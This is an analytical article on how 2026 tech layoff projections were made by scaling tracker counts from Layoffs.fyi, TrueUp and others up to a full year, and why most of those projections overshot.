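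For CNews's projection of 128,500 to come true, tech companies worldwide would have had to stop laying people off for the remaining 112 days of the year. The rounded figure of 130,000 left room for only 1,464 more layoffs, or about 13 a day. *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October Netflix announced about 1,000 cuts and the software company HubSpot nearly 660. Those cuts alone would take the total past 130,000, unless Roger Lee of Layoffs.fyi lowered other entries.

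Pudhari's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), an Indian article in Marathi published on 30 November, could make the CNews figure look correct, but its count is almost certainly an old reading from Layoffs.fyi. The headline and description put the year's layoffs at 129,488, while the text dates that count to 7 September and gives 296 companies. Layoffs.fyi listed 289 companies on 2 September and 299 on 10 September. Its total on 10 September was 952 lower than Pudhari's count, which points to another small downward revision.

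### Dividing by days and multiplying by 365

The other projections use linear extrapolation, which assumes that layoffs will continue at the average daily rate for the year so far:

year-end estimate = (count so far ÷ days elapsed) × 365

On 6 August, the 218th day of the year, Layoffs.fyi's count was 125,759, an average of 577 a day. At that pace, the total for the year would be about 210,600. The same calculation using the count of 128,536 on 10 September, day 253, gives about 185,400. The estimate fell by about 25,000 because the count rose by only 2,777 in those five weeks.

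The estimate would have been much higher in early June. SightsIn Plus' *Tech Layoffs Cross 1 Lakh in 2026 as May Job Cuts Surge* (2026) gave Layoffs.fyi's total as 116,739, a pace of about 271,400 for the year. There had just been nearly 28,900 layoffs in May, compared with 10,577 in May 2025. Over the next two months the total rose by only 148 a day, partly because Lee seems to have lowered some large entries.

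Free Press Journal reported that the total fell to 123,305 on 2 September. Because the formula magnifies such corrections, each layoff that Lee had removed lowered the year-end estimate by about 1.5 layoffs.

TrueUp's higher count gives a higher estimate. Its pace in early August was 787 a day, or about 287,000 for the year.

### Was the 210,000 a forecast by Layoffs.fyi?

AlgeriaTech describes a year-end total of about 210,000 as "Layoffs.fyi's own projection", but doesn't link to one. The figure is more likely a reporter's calculation, since applying the formula to the 6 August count gives almost exactly that number.

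The Layoffs.fyi press page and a 21 September copy of its home page both give yearly figures, but neither has a year-end estimate. 凤凰网 traces the 125,759 figure to the American magazine Fast Company and doesn't mention 210,000. Lee could have given the estimate elsewhere, such as in his monthly newsletter, but anyone could have calculated it without him.

CNews and AlgeriaTech thus both credited Layoffs.fyi with year-end figures, about 81,500 apart, that it probably never published.

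### The projections from February to September

| Month (2026) | Count used | Days elapsed | Year-end figure | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 30,700 | 41 | 273,305 | RationalFX |
| March | 59,121 | 84 | 265,000 | TrueUp |
| April | probably 80,117 | 90 | over 300,000 | probably TradingPlatforms |
| July | 156,975 | 197 | 290,842 | TradingPlatforms |
| August | 125,759 | 218 | about 210,000 | Layoffs.fyi |
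| August | 164,864 | 224 | 268,640 | TradingPlatforms |
| September | 128,536 | 253 | almost 130,000 | Layoffs.fyi, misread by CNews |

The February projection is in The Manila Times' *Global tech layoffs top 30,000 in early 2026* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of days its count covers, but scaling the count from 41 days to a full year gives exactly 273,305. The six-digit estimate looks precise, but it depends on less than six weeks of data.

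A month later, Network World's *Tech layoffs surpass 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) gave RationalFX's count as 45,363. If that count ran to the article's date, 11 March, the same formula would give about 236,500 for the year. That would be slightly below RationalFX's estimate of 245,000 for 2025, whereas its February projection was well above it.

IBTimes UK published the March projection of 265,000, along with TrueUp's pace of 704 a day. But 704 a day comes to 257,000 over a year, and the article doesn't explain the extra 8,000.

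The April projection of over 300,000 fits TradingPlatforms' count for the first quarter, which would give about 325,000.

TradingPlatforms' estimates then fell through the summer, though its publicity didn't always reflect that. In early August, ITEdgeNews' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13,000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026) described layoffs as "accelerating once again" and on track to pass TrueUp's 246,000 for 2025. Within about a week, TradingPlatforms analyst Stanislava Savisheva told ITEdgeNews that the pace had "slowed considerably over the summer".

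Both descriptions have some basis. TradingPlatforms added about 256 layoffs a day from 2 July to 8 August, and then about 359 a day until 12 August. But to pass 246,000 by the end of the year, it would have needed to add about 575 a day after that. The count was "on track" only because its average for the year, 736 a day, included the large spring layoffs.

Savisheva said the projection depended on the pace continuing. She said companies might be pausing before larger cuts in the autumn, which could push the total well above 268,640. She also asked whether the quiet summer was a lasting change, but the headline number was based on the assumption that it wasn't.

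### How one early layoff inflates the estimate

Linear extrapolation assumes that very large cuts will keep happening. This assumption has a larger effect on estimates made earlier in the year.

Amazon accounted for 16,000 of the 30,700 layoffs in RationalFX's February count. The projection scaled 41 days up to 365, which multiplied the count by 8.9 and turned Amazon's single round into about 142,400 layoffs. That is more than half of the projected total of 273,305, and almost as many layoffs as Layoffs.fyi counted at all companies in 2024.

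Counting Amazon's round once and extrapolating only the other 14,700 layoffs gives about 146,900. This would have been a poor forecast too, because it assumes no other large layoff, and Oracle's came seven weeks later. Amazon's 16,000 layoffs are of very little use in predicting how many people Oracle or Meta will lay off.

Oracle's layoffs had a similar effect in spring. The tracker Skillsyncer had counted 100,443 layoffs by the end of April, according to Voronoi, including 30,254 at Oracle, which made up about 61% of the tracker's March total. Extrapolating the whole count gives about 305,500 layoffs for the year, while extrapolating only the other layoffs and adding Oracle's once gives about 243,700.

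If early estimates of Oracle's layoffs were also about 9,000 too high, that error alone would have added more than 27,000 to a projection made at the end of April.

A projection can avoid some of this by using the recent pace. TrueUp's count rose from nearly 160,000 around the end of June to 174,721 on about 10 August. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 200,000 by 23 October, compared with about 233,000 at the average pace for the year to date. The count on 23 October was 196,349, according to Gonzales.

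### What happened after the summer

That October reading is the latest known for TrueUp. At its pace of 663 a day, the year's total would be about 242,100, slightly below TrueUp's 2025 total. Even this is probably too high, because TrueUp's count grew by only 292 a day between early August and 23 October. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will end the year at about 216,500.

TrueUp's count would have to rise by 995 layoffs a day over the last 69 days of the year to reach the March projection of 265,000, and by more than 1,300 a day to reach the 287,000 implied by its August pace.

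TradingPlatforms and RationalFX have no later totals to compare with their projections. TrueUp's count is the best substitute, since both firms use it as a source and usually reported lower totals than TrueUp. Even TrueUp would have to count almost 1,050 layoffs a day after 23 October to reach TradingPlatforms' projection of 268,640, so that projection is very likely too high.

The latest dated count from Layoffs.fyi is 128,536, on 10 September. To reach 210,000 by the end of the year, it would have to rise by more than 700 a day, but it had risen by only 79 a day since early August, after corrections.

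October doesn't seem to have been much busier. EconoTimes reports that the Indian business channel NDTV Profit put the month's tech cuts at more than 5,000, including announced plans and media estimates. eBay planned to cut about 9% of its staff, which Reuters estimated at 1,100 jobs, and the navigation company TomTom planned to cut about 200 jobs. eBay and HubSpot expect to complete most of their cuts in the first quarter of 2027, so a tracker that used departure dates would not count most of those jobs in 2026.

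If Layoffs.fyi's count kept growing by 79 a day after 10 September, it would end the year at about 137,400, or about 146,600 if it grew by 5,000 a month. The "almost 130,000" in CNews may therefore be closer to the tracker's final total than the 210,000, even though CNews arrived at it by mistake.

### Testing the formula on a nearly complete year

The US technology figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas show what linear extrapolation would have predicted at different points in 2025 and 2026.

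| Extrapolated from the end of | Estimate for 2025 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 88,200 | 262,500 |
| May | 180,600 | 298,900 |
| June | 153,700 | 280,600 |
| July | 153,700 | 256,600 |
| August | 153,600 | 233,000 |
| October | 169,500 | 205,900 |
| Announced | 154,445 | 178,450 by 30 November |

In 2025, the formula's estimates from June, July and August were all within 900 of the final total. Their accuracy was partly luck, because tech companies announced 51,297 cuts from September to November and only 909 in December, which together averaged about the same monthly rate as before.

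The year-end projections were far off in 2026. For the August estimate to come true, tech companies would have to announce about 54,600 cuts in December, far more than the 38,242 they announced in May, the highest monthly total so far this year. The May estimate was even further off because the months with the most cuts all came before it.

The slowdown also shows in technology's share of all announced cuts. International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) puts that share at more than a quarter for the first eleven months. In November alone, technology accounted for 6,949 of the 75,321 cuts Blumenfeld reported, or about 9%.

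Extrapolation can also produce an estimate that is too low. The RationalFX tally of 184,000 that IEEE ComSoc reported on 25 October 2025 extrapolates to about 225,400 for the full year, but RationalFX later put the total at roughly 245,000. Some of the difference may have come from older layoffs that the firm added late, or from greater use of TrueUp's data. A quiet summer in 2026 therefore didn't guarantee a quiet autumn, although US tech companies had one, according to Challenger's figures.

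### Forecasts for single companies and for 2027

Reporters also predicted large layoffs at individual companies. In March, IBTimes UK wrote that Meta was reportedly planning to cut up to 15,000 more people. Meta announced 8,000 layoffs in April, and by September Layoffs.fyi had counted only 10,400 at the company that year.

In August, ITEdgeNews suggested that Oracle might eliminate close to 50,000 jobs by the end of 2026. Oracle was reportedly preparing another round of layoffs, and some publications speculated that it could be larger than the last one. TradingPlatforms had counted 25,754 job cuts at Oracle, so the company would have had to cut about 24,000 more. TrueUp's total for all companies rose by only 21,628 between early August and 23 October, so TrueUp is very unlikely to have listed a new Oracle round of that size by then.

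Semjonova wrote in August that layoffs since 2022 could reach a million "as early as next year" if the pace continued. Layoffs.fyi's yearly totals add up to about 831,000 by 6 August. At the average rate for 2026 up to that day, the total would pass a million in late May 2027. If 2026 instead ends at 137,000 to 147,000, reaching a million in 2027 would take another 148,000 to 158,000 layoffs that year, about as many as in 2024.
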